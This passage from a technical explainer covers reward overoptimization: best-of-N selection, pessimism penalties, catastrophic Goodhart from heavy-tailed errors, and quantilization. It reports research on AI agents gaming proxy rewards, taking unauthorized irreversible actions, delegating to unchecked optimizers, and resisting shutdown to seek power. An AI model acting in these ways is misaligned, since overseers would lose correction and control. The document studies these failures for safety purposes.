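Some of the improvement from caution may also come from filtering out badly formatted responses. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number after a special marker. In one case, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 responses was a long, wrong answer without the marker, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. The researchers note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some don't follow the required format, and the penalty filters these out. A simple format check might have achieved some of the same gain.

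A familiar response can also be a bad one. If the language model usually makes the same mistake on a certain kind of problem, the mistake is typical and gets a small penalty. The same would be true of a harmful habit common in the base model's responses.

### Restraining the whole distribution or single responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative. The method's guarantee covers every pattern of errors with a given average size, including patterns in which any rare response might be badly overrated. The method therefore limits selection of all rare responses, including good ones. Caution can still select a rare response if its features look familiar. In a comparison on GSM8K, selection was about as stable with caution alone as with caution and the chi-squared method combined.

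In return, caution lacks the general guarantee, though a result has been proven for a simplified case in which responses are random vectors and rewards are linear functions of them. The reward model is exactly right in some directions and can be badly wrong in all others, and the prediction network's error measures how far a response extends in those other directions. As N grows, the value of the response that caution selects approaches that of the best candidate in relative terms, while best-of-N keeps losing a fixed fraction of the best candidate's value. The proof assumes that the reward model errs only on responses that are unfamiliar to the prediction network. If an overrated response is familiar, caution fails as a penalty does on the commuter's river road, while the chi-squared method still limits how often the system can select that response.

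### Agents that take actions

The main tests of these methods count correct answers. All wrong answers to a math problem are equally bad, so the results don't show whether the methods avoid harmful actions. *From Curiosity to Caution* predicts that caution will carry over to safety tasks but does not test this, and Wang and colleagues list safety and embodied agents among the areas still to explore.

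Agents already select actions in similar ways. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), an agent in a physical or simulated environment proposes N actions at each step. A second model judges each action several times, and the agent takes the one with the highest average verdict. Averaging removes some of the noise in the verdicts but doesn't penalize an action whose verdicts vary. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) finds that extra attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but that agents gain less in practice because they often fail to pick the successful one.

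Some agents can also decline to act. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes systems that simulate the outcome of an action and go ahead only if they predict success. Another system writes new candidates when it has low confidence in all the current ones. Best-of-N always returns the top candidate, even if every candidate is bad. But a threshold on predicted success still lets through actions whose success the system overestimates.

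Rules like these need reliable estimates of confidence, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes are difficult to obtain when agents use tools. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested several uncertainty measures on tool-using agents. Some worked unreliably on new tasks or models, and some indicated more uncertainty when the agent had succeeded. The tests used records of completed runs, so they don't show whether acting on the measures during a run would have prevented harm. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) observes that reinforcement learning on an agent's decisions tends to shrink the gap in uncertainty between its right and wrong actions, which leads to overconfident mistakes. The paper adds a term to the reward to maintain this gap.

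Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, come closer to measuring harm. They trained a controller for agents that carry out tasks with software tools in a simulated environment. At each step, the controller chooses whether the agent should ask the user a question, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. It scores each option by

predicted success − λ·predicted cost − η·predicted risk of a critical error,

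where a critical error is an irreversible action that the agent takes without the required authorization. To train the controller, the researchers saved the state of the environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every available option from each one and recorded what followed.

The researchers tested three sizes of agent on new types of task. The controller raised the average score for all three, although two of the gains might be due to chance. Critical errors became more frequent in every evaluation for which the researchers report them. The researchers describe the work as "a task-competence result and not a safety one".

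The scoring rule may help explain the increase. It penalizes the predicted risk of an error but not the uncertainty of that prediction, so the controller will tend to select options whose risk it underestimates. The predictions were probably noisy, because each training label came from a single run. When the researchers repeated the labeling three times, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points. The penalty was also small in practice. The training settings they list give a critical error the same weight as a failed task, and critical errors followed 3 to 5 percent of the time whichever kind of action the agent took first, so differences in predicted success could easily outweigh such small differences in risk.

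## How strong the penalty should be and what it costs

Each rule described so far has a setting for how cautious to be, such as the penalty weight λ in V − λu. With a larger λ, the rule rejects more overestimated actions, but it also rejects more good actions that are unusual.

Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between a familiar action, known to be worth 1, and an unfamiliar action that is different each time. The true values of the unfamiliar actions vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about one in six is better than the familiar action. The system sees only a score V, whose error has a standard deviation of u, and takes the unfamiliar action if V − λu is above 1. Over 100 choices, its average total gain compared with always taking the familiar action is:

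| λ | Small errors (u = 0.5) | Large errors (u = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.4 | −16.6 |
| 0.5 | +5.9 | −6.6 |
| 2 | +3.5 | +0.2 |

A system that knew the true values would gain 8.3. With small errors, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 loses about 40 percent of the gain. With large errors, λ = 0.5 is far too low, and even the best setting is barely better than never trying anything unfamiliar. The best λ in this example equals u, so the best penalty, λu, grows with the square of the error. This follows from Smith and Winkler's formula, which here gives the score a weight of 1/(1 + u²).

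The best λ also depends on how bad the worst actions are. Suppose one in 1,000 unfamiliar actions is a disaster worth −1,000, and its score doesn't reflect this. Unfamiliar actions are then worth 1 less on average, and the best λ for small errors rises from 0.5 to 3. With that λ, the system takes an unfamiliar action about 1 percent of the time instead of 13 percent. A developer who had never seen such a disaster would have no reason to set λ that high.

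### Why the tails of the errors matter

A standard deviation describes the typical size of an error but not how often errors are many times larger. Suppose a designer sets λ = 4, so that the penalty is four standard deviations, and the system scores 10,000 candidates. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that at least one candidate is overrated by more than the penalty is about 27 percent. If they follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, about 31 candidates will be overrated by that much. Choosing the highest score favors these candidates.

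A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Formally, e^(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. The t-distribution is heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

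### Catastrophic Goodhart

With the usual KL penalty, reinforcement learning maximizes a policy's average proxy score minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty can fail completely when the errors in the proxy score are heavy-tailed. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with almost no KL divergence and no more true value than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

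Their proof raises the probability of a few responses with extreme scores. Suppose the chance that a base response scores above t is 1/t³, so only one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1 percent of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If the policy instead gives responses that score above a billion, but only once in 100,000 times, its average score rises by about 15,000 and the divergence is only 0.0005. The divergence stays small because it includes only the logarithm of the increase in the extreme responses' probability, multiplied by how often the policy gives them.

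With a light tail, extreme scores are too rare for this to work. If the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t), giving responses that score above 1,000 one percent of the time raises the average score by about 10 but produces a divergence of about 10, as much as taking the best of 60,000 candidates. Using more extreme responses does not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

The policy in the heavy-tailed case gives ordinary responses 99.999 percent of the time, so its average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed, the policy's average cannot end up above the base model's as the divergence approaches zero. The average could still end up lower if the rare responses were harmful enough.

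If error and true value are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's average true value rises without limit as β approaches zero. The researchers find the same contrast in a simpler method, which picks a random response from those scoring above a threshold. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors have the same distribution, responses scoring above 10 have an average true value of about 5, and those scoring above 100 average about 50. If the errors have the 1/t³ tail instead, the averages are about 0.3 and 0.03. A single huge error is then by far the most likely explanation of an extreme score, so the score provides almost no information about true value.

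The chi-squared penalty behind InferenceTimePessimism is stricter. Raising the average score by g requires a chi-squared divergence of at least g² divided by the variance of the base scores. If that variance is finite, the average score cannot rise without limit while the divergence stays near zero.

The scores from existing reward models do not seem to be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Outputting the best sequence from this search 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. They could not search every sequence, and future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, as a trading agent's profits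 are. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but the agent would then have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

Strict selection can fail even when errors have light tails, if the errors depend on true value. In an example from the paper, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about any response worth more than 1 or less than −1, and for the rest it has normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A mediocre response with a large error reaches a very high score far more often than an excellent response does, so strict selection returns responses worth no more than about 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence like this explains why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall even though reward models appear light-tailed.

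Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the Goodhart effect when both are light-tailed, and they give an example of overoptimization with a heavy-tailed discrepancy. The example from Kwa and colleagues suggests that light tails are reassuring only under some restriction on how errors depend on true value.

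### Setting caution separately for each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* adjusts its caution to each prompt. It scales scores to lie between 0 and 1, and uses "heavy-tailed" to mean that many responses score near the maximum. Kwa and colleagues use the term in a different sense, which can't apply to bounded scores. In *Best-of-Tails*, the chance that a score is within a distance g of 1 is roughly g^(1/κ), where a larger κ means a heavier tail. The share of responses scoring above 0.9 is 63 percent when κ = 5 and one in 10 billion when κ = 0.1.

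The theory bounds how far the selected responses fall short of the best possible ones in true value:

sampling error − gain + √(C − 1)·(ε + s) + √(1 + χ²)·ε.

The sampling error comes from the limited number of candidates, and the gain is the increase in average proxy score over the base distribution. C is the coverage coefficient of the best policy, ε is the reward model's typical error, and s is the typical size of its scores. The last term, called distortion, grows with χ², the chi-squared divergence of the selected responses from the base distribution. Harder selection increases both gain and distortion. The coverage term is the same for every selection rule and can be large. With C = 10 and s = 0.5, it is at least 1.5, which is more than the largest possible shortfall. The bound is therefore useful for comparing rules but not for predicting their results.

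Pessimism suits heavy tails because distortion is then the main concern, and optimism suits light ones because only hard selection finds the few best responses. The method moves between the two as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and sort them by score.
2. Take the top K, where K is about √N, and compare each one's distance from 1 with that of the next candidate down, number K + 1. The average logarithm of these ratios is the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of κ.
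3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts.
4. Pick a candidate at random with weights [1 + (α − 1)·V/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential in the score. At α = 2 they are linear, similar to those in InferenceTimePessimism. With λ = 0.1 and exponential weights, a candidate that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5. That ratio falls to 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

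Suppose K = 3 and the fourth-best candidate is 0.1 below the maximum. If the top three are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09 below it, the estimated κ is 0.34. If they are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 below it, κ is 2.5. With κ₀ = 1, α is 1.25 for the first prompt and 1.72 for the second, so selection is more cautious on the second. Scores may also crowd near the maximum because a question is easy and most answers are right, in which case caution does little harm.

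The researchers tested the method on math and science questions with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. With one combination of models on competition math, it was more accurate than every fixed rule. With another combination on multiple-choice questions, it matched best-of-N, and in a third case, on grade-school math, it behaved like the pessimistic method. It also kept its gains at large N on open-ended instructions, where scores from a separate reward model served as the true value. The Hill estimator can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates. The method still needs a value for λ, and the formula for α is a heuristic, since the theory supports only its direction.

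### The case against added pessimism

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that ordinary best-of-N needs less correction than earlier theory suggested. Huang and colleagues judged selection methods by average true value and found best-of-N suboptimal. Sriraman and Block instead use the win rate, which many evaluations report. It is the chance that the selected response is truly better than a random response from the base distribution, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's quality by its pairwise error ε, roughly how often it misjudges which of two base responses is better. Developers usually train reward models on such comparisons.

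Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of a target distribution's win rate by at most

N·ε + E_N,

where E_N is the part of the target's probability that exceeds N times the base probability. Drawing more candidates shrinks E_N but gives the reward model's errors more influence. The researchers prove that no method using only samples and scores can guarantee a better balance, so best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

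Best-of-N still overoptimizes if N is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws N candidates and picks one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. No response can become more than M times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The developer still has to choose M, but with M fixed, the guarantee does not get worse as N grows. An agent that selects this way is called a quantilizer, with q = 1/M.

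They also construct a case in which the chi-squared method does much worse than this variant. In a numerical example, 98 percent of base responses are ordinary, with a true value of 0.5 and a reward model score of 0. Another 1.99 percent are excellent, with a true value of 1 but a score of only 0.1. The remaining 0.01 percent are bad, with a true value of 0, but the reward model scores them 1.

| Selection rule | Bad responses | Win rate |
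|---|---|---|
| Random base response | 0.01% | 50% |
| Random choice from the top 2% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Best of 225 | 2.2% | 96.3% |
| Chi-squared method at its best setting | 4.8% | 94.3% |
| Best of 10,000 | 63% | 36% |

The reward model ranks nearly every pair correctly, but the differences between its scores are misleading. The chi-squared method weights responses by those differences, so it strongly favors the bad responses over the excellent ones. Best-of-N and the top-2-percent rule use only the order of the scores. If the bad responses are even rarer and the excellent ones score closer to 0, the chi-squared method can fall short of the target by arbitrarily many times as much as the best top-fraction rule does.

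This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, whose guarantee is useful only if the scores are close to the true values on average. Here the typical error is about 0.5. The two papers therefore differ in their goals for a selection method and their assumptions about the reward model.

The choice of objective matters even more when some responses are dangerous. Suppose the bad responses are worth −1,000 instead of 0. They were already the worst, so the ranking and every win rate in the table stay the same. But the average value of a random choice from the top 2 percent falls from about 1 to −4, and that of the best of 225 falls to about −21. Picking a random base response now has the highest average value of any rule in the table, 0.41, although it wins only half its comparisons. A catastrophe lowers the win rate by only one lost comparison, so the optimality of tuned best-of-N is little evidence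 that it avoids catastrophes. Sriraman and Block prove that when values are unbounded, the loss in average true value can be arbitrarily large even if the pairwise error is small.

### Tuning requires true values

To choose N, M or λ well, a developer has to know how wrong the reward model is. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose an algorithm called HedgeTune that finds the best setting from a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true values. For best-of-N, it works as follows:

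1. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, so that u runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring response to 1 for the highest.
2. Use the sample to estimate the true value r(u) at each percentile.
3. Find the N at which adding candidates stops raising the average true value. The winner of N candidates has percentile u with density N·u^(N−1), so this is where the integral of r(u)·(1 + N ln u)·u^(N−1) is zero.

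Suppose an AI samples N responses and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose also that a response's true value equals its score percentile, except that the highest-scoring responses are worthless. The best N is 4 if the worthless group is the top 5 percent, about 10 if it is the top 1 percent, and about 31 if it is the top 0.1 percent.

The algorithm relies on a theorem that average true value has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true value, but it needs a further condition, such as true value rising and then falling as the proxy score increases. If true value rises, falls and rises again, the average can have two turning points, and the algorithm might stop at the wrong one.

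In a synthetic test, the researchers took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy correct except at the top, where higher scores meant lower true value. Even when this affected only the top 5 percent, a tuned, softer version of best-of-N achieved about 10 percent more true value than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. They also trained reward models on a gold model's preferences, following Coste and colleagues, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Tuning found the peak in gold-model score where overoptimization occurred, but when the proxy always disagreed with the gold model, it was best to ignore the proxy.

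Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that a main limitation is needing true values. They suggest calibrating once, using a language model as judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. If the model used for calibration shares the cheaper model's errors, the calibration will lead to selecting too hard.

Rare errors are a problem even with a perfect judge. If only the top-scoring 0.1 percent of responses are worthless, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. More candidates would then always appear to help. A developer who therefore used N = 1,000 would get an average true value of 0.37, compared with 0.94 at the best N. Labeling the highest-scoring responses first would reveal this flaw sooner. It would not reveal a harmful response that the base model produces once in ten million tries, because a calibration sample would almost certainly not include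 one.

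## Quantilization: choosing at random from the better actions

A quantilizer has a guarantee that doesn't require anyone to measure the proxy score's errors, provided the designers trust the source of its actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* explains that a quantilizer takes a random action from the top few percent of a base distribution, which might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. This makes it a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score.

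### The ceiling on hidden cost

A q-quantilizer works as follows:

1. Rank all actions by proxy score.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their total probability under the base distribution reaches q. If the last action would push the total above q, keep only part of its probability.
3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability kept for it.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it takes the highest-scoring action that the base distribution can produce.

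Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The kept actions have a total base probability of q, so step 3 multiplies their probabilities by 1/q, and the other actions get zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let the hidden cost c(a) be the amount by which the proxy score exceeds the true value, and assume for now that it is never negative. Then

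Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ p(a)·c(a).

The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

The proof uses no estimate of uncertainty, and the designer needn't know which actions the proxy overrates, so the bound covers confident errors like the one about the commuter's river road. The bound requires only that the average hidden cost of actions drawn from the base distribution be small.

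In the following example, 0.1 percent of base actions are disastrous, and proxy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the worst case, the disastrous actions have the highest scores.

| q | Chance of disaster in the worst case | Chance if disasters score like other actions | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.75 |
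| 0.01 | 10% | 0.1% | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.1% | 3.37 |

Each tenfold reduction in q adds less to the score than the one before, but it always raises the ceiling tenfold. If a disaster has a hidden cost of 100 and other actions have none, the average true value is at least 0.75 at q = 0.1, but could be as low as −7.3 at q = 0.01. The highest guaranteed average is about 0.9, at a q of roughly 0.2. If a disaster has a hidden cost of 1,000, the guaranteed average is negative at every q, and a default action worth 0 is better.

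Taylor also proved that no rule offers a better trade-off. If a rule makes some action t times as likely as the base distribution does, all the hidden cost could fall on that action, making the expected cost t times as high. A rule that guarantees at most a 1/q-fold increase therefore cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Among such rules, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy score because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows.

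The guarantee depends on choosing at random. If the base distribution spreads its probability evenly over a million actions, a rule that always takes the same action makes that action a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the same problem affects methods that maximize a weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human demonstrations. If these methods select a single action from a continuous range, their possible loss has no limit.

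### Best-of-N has the same ceiling

Best-of-N can select an action a only if a is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N·p(a). The quantilizer's upper bound therefore also applies to best-of-N, with N in place of 1/q. For example, choosing the best of 16 responses can't make a harmful response more than 16 times as likely as it was in the base model.

The same argument applies to every rule that returns one of N draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies one such rule, which uses a temperature setting to move smoothly between the base distribution and the reward-maximizing one. InferenceTimePessimism uses a chi-squared penalty to limit the average increase in probability instead of the largest increase.

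Best-of-N usually stays somewhat below its ceiling. In the example with 0.1 percent disasters, its worst-case chance of disaster is 9.5 percent with 100 candidates and 63 percent with 1,000, compared with 10 and 100 percent for the corresponding quantilizers. Its average proxy score is also lower for the same ceiling. The best of 100 candidates averages 2.51, compared with 2.67 for a random action from the top 1 percent.

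No one can rank every possible response of a language model, so Sriraman and Block's variant samples K candidates and picks at random from the best qK. The ceiling on each action's probability still holds exactly. If the model produces action a with probability p(a), then a appears K·p(a) times on average among the candidates. The system picks each candidate with a probability of at most 1/(qK), so the chance of returning a is at most p(a)/q.

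### When quantilizing beats imitation and maximization

The assumption that the proxy never understates an action's value matters a great deal. Carey separates the true value into the proxy score and a hidden part, which can be positive or negative. The demonstrations must be good enough that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution. Which strategy has the best guarantee then depends on what the proxy might leave out:

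| What the hidden part can be | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any cost, but only limited benefits | Quantilizing at a suitable q |
| Any benefit, but only limited costs | Imitating or maximizing |
| Any cost and any benefit | Imitating |

In the first case, if the hidden benefit of an action is at most c, the quantilizer's average true value is at least

average proxy score − k/q − (1 − q)·c/q.

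With k = 0.1, c = 0 and q = 0.1, the guarantee is 1 below the average proxy score. If hidden benefits can be as large as 1, the guarantee drops to 10 below that average. Even modest benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset large costs in the base distribution's average.

In the second case, hidden costs have a limit, so a maximizer can't lose more than that. Suppose the highest proxy score is 10, the average is 2 and k is 1. If no hidden cost exceeds 5, maximizing guarantees 5 and imitating guarantees 1. If hidden costs can reach 20, maximizing guarantees only −10, so imitating has the better guarantee. A quantilizer's guarantee is never higher than the better of these two.

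In an example of the third case, half of an engineer's plans include a backup, which takes time, and the proxy rewards only speed. The engineer's average result may be excellent because the backups prevent heavy losses. A quantilizer that selects fast plans will rarely make backups, and the engineer's good average does not limit how much the quantilizer might lose.

The third case is probably common because people take many precautions that nobody thinks to include in a score. The first case is more plausible for a narrow task where the demonstrators already avoid serious mistakes, the score rewards useful precautions, and a moderate improvement on human performance is enough. Even then, imitating the demonstrators is better if the top-scoring actions score only slightly higher than the rest.

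### Experiments with games and simulated robots

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the proxy reward differed from the true one. In Mountain Car, the aim was to drive a car over a hill quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

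People supplied 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. Carey compared the quantilizer with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without reaching the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

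Theory predicted the opposite pattern. Video Pinball was the only task with a guarantee, because its hidden part is never positive. The theory assumes that the agent samples from the true base distribution, but Carey's networks imitated a limited set of recordings. The top 1 percent is about 38 demonstrations for Hopper and only about 4 for Video Pinball. A small q therefore leaves little data to learn from, which can outweigh the benefit of better demonstrations.

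*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that see a false reward in some states. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The paper's quantilizing agent first explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ and stays there.

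The guarantee requires high rewards to be common, meaning that for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states must have a true reward of δ or more. If at most a fraction f of all states are corrupt, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, and the agent's average loss per step is at most 1 − (1 − √f)². With 0.1 percent of states corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the loss is at most about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, agents that maximize the observed reward can lose almost all the available reward.

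The researchers tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile appeared to pay 1 but really paid nothing, while one, two or four goal tiles paid 0.9. Average true reward after a million steps was:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning, a standard maximizer | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
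| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer did much better when good options outnumbered the corrupt one. Results still varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.4 even with four goal tiles. An agent that chooses one tile and stays there will sometimes choose the corrupt one. That risk is acceptable if the worst outcome is earning nothing, but less so if it is irreversible harm.

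Everitt and colleagues also show that choosing at random among the top policies gives no protection if thousands of policies all collect their reward from the same corrupt state. They therefore propose sampling policies that collect their rewards from separate sets of states, but say that this version is unsuitable for practical use.

There is little evidence on quantilization from language models. *Scalable Soft Optimization* (Kolb, 2025), a project plan for the research program AI Safety Camp, proposes approximating it in ordinary reinforcement learning by smoothly capping the total reward at a threshold, so that the model gains nothing by going far beyond it. The plan suggests testing this on small language models, with a larger reward model standing in for the true value. The *Quantilization* page on the forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical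 design.

### Harmful base distributions

The ceiling is a multiple of the base distribution's risk. If 5 percent of actions drawn from the base distribution are harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer may choose a harmful action up to half the time. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution.

One approach is to build a safer distribution out of several. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm that draws a response from one of k models at random. It then computes how likely each model was to give that response, and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all k. If it accepts no response in R rounds, it returns no answer.

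In each round, the chance of returning a particular response is the average of its s lowest likelihoods, which is no higher than its average likelihood under the safest s models. The total risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of those s models. For example, if two models never give a particular dangerous response and a third gives it 10 percent of the time, the algorithm with s = 2 never gives it. But if every model has the same harmful tendency, the algorithm will not remove it. A quantilizer could use the accepted responses as its base distribution.

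### Long plans and repeated decisions

A series of fairly likely steps can add up to a very unlikely plan. If a person takes each of ten steps one time in ten, they would carry out the whole plan once in ten billion tries. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer at every step might follow this plan every time, because the quantilizer can make each step up to 10 times as likely as it is for the person, and therefore the whole plan up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

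The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete plans, but it then optimizes much more weakly. If a 0.1-quantilizer over ten-step plans spread its selection evenly, it would discard only about the worst 21 percent of options at each step.

A simple way to quantilize over complete runs is to imitate those whose total reward exceeds a threshold, but some runs exceed it only through luck. Suppose that only a winning lottery ticket brings a reward above the threshold, and that one ticket in 1,000 wins. Every successful run then includes buying a ticket, so an agent that imitates these runs always buys one and nearly always loses. Kolb warns that this approach can make an agent seek or avoid risk depending on the situation. Taylor's original version avoids this problem by ranking plans by expected value, but Kolb considers that version infeasible to break down into individual actions.

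Risk also accumulates over separate decisions. A 1 percent chance of disaster per decision, the ceiling for q = 0.1 in the earlier example, becomes a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent decisions, compared with about 10 percent for the base distribution. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Sudden failure as q falls

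Lowering q may improve results for a while and then make them much worse. A small model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows how. It has five possible outputs, with base probabilities of 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 percent. Their proxy scores are 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1, and their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. A quantilizer applied to these numbers would get:

| q | Average proxy score | Average true value |
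|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The best result, 0.79, is higher than best-of-N's peak of 0.68. But as with best-of-N, the proxy score doesn't show when to stop. The ceiling limits how bad things can get at a given q, but it doesn't show which q is best.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, predicts that quantilizers will lose too much performance to be worth using, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and not just the harmful part. This is a serious limitation when the aim is to go far beyond human ability. If people would produce an excellent plan once in a trillion tries, a 0.01-quantilizer based on their behavior would produce it at most once in ten billion.

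A quantilizer should be compared with what a maximizer actually achieves, not with the maximizer's proxy score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will do worse than one that ignores it. In those conditions, pursuing the extra proxy score that a quantilizer gives up would have been harmful. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can use the same proxy to improve on current performance.

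### Delegation, power and short descriptions

A quantilizer has no particular reason to build other quantilizers. When it writes a new version of itself or hands a task to another program, it chooses among high-scoring designs, and a maximizer may be one of them. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. That seems reasonable if the base distribution is ordinary office work, but less so if it is programming, since programmers often run optimization software. If one in 1,000 actions in the base distribution starts a dangerous optimizer, and these actions score highest, a 0.001-quantilizer always starts one.

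Another objection is that quantilizers can still tend to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules it examines. The argument is based on counting outcomes. Suppose a system can reach three outcomes if it stays on and only one if it allows a shutdown. If someone scores the four outcomes at random, there is a three in four chance that the best one requires staying on. Staying on is therefore better for most possible goals.

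In this example, an agent sampling from the uniform base distribution already stays on 75 percent of the time, so the ceiling offers no protection. If the base distribution is instead the behavior of people who comply with shutdown requests 999 times out of 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer refuses at most 1 percent of the time, whatever its goal. The objection is a strong reason not to use a uniform distribution over outcomes, but a weaker reason not to use human behavior as the base.

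A third argument treats a quantilizer as an optimizer with a limited output. An optimizer can match a q-quantilizer by picking a good plan from a list of about 1/q random ones, and identifying its choice takes log₂(1/q) bits. That is about 10 bits for q = 0.001 and 20 for q = 0.000001. Conversely, suppose the base distribution assigns a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ to every plan with an n-bit description. Then a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as the best n-bit plan. Limiting the number of bits may provide little safety, because a short output can do great harm, for instance by launching a powerful program.

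The second half of the argument depends on the base distribution giving simple plans a high probability. A distribution of human behavior need not do so, because a harmful plan may take only a few words to describe and still be something no trusted person would do. But designers usually have only a learned model of how trusted people behave, and such a model may well favor simple plans.

### Why a learned imitation is a weak base

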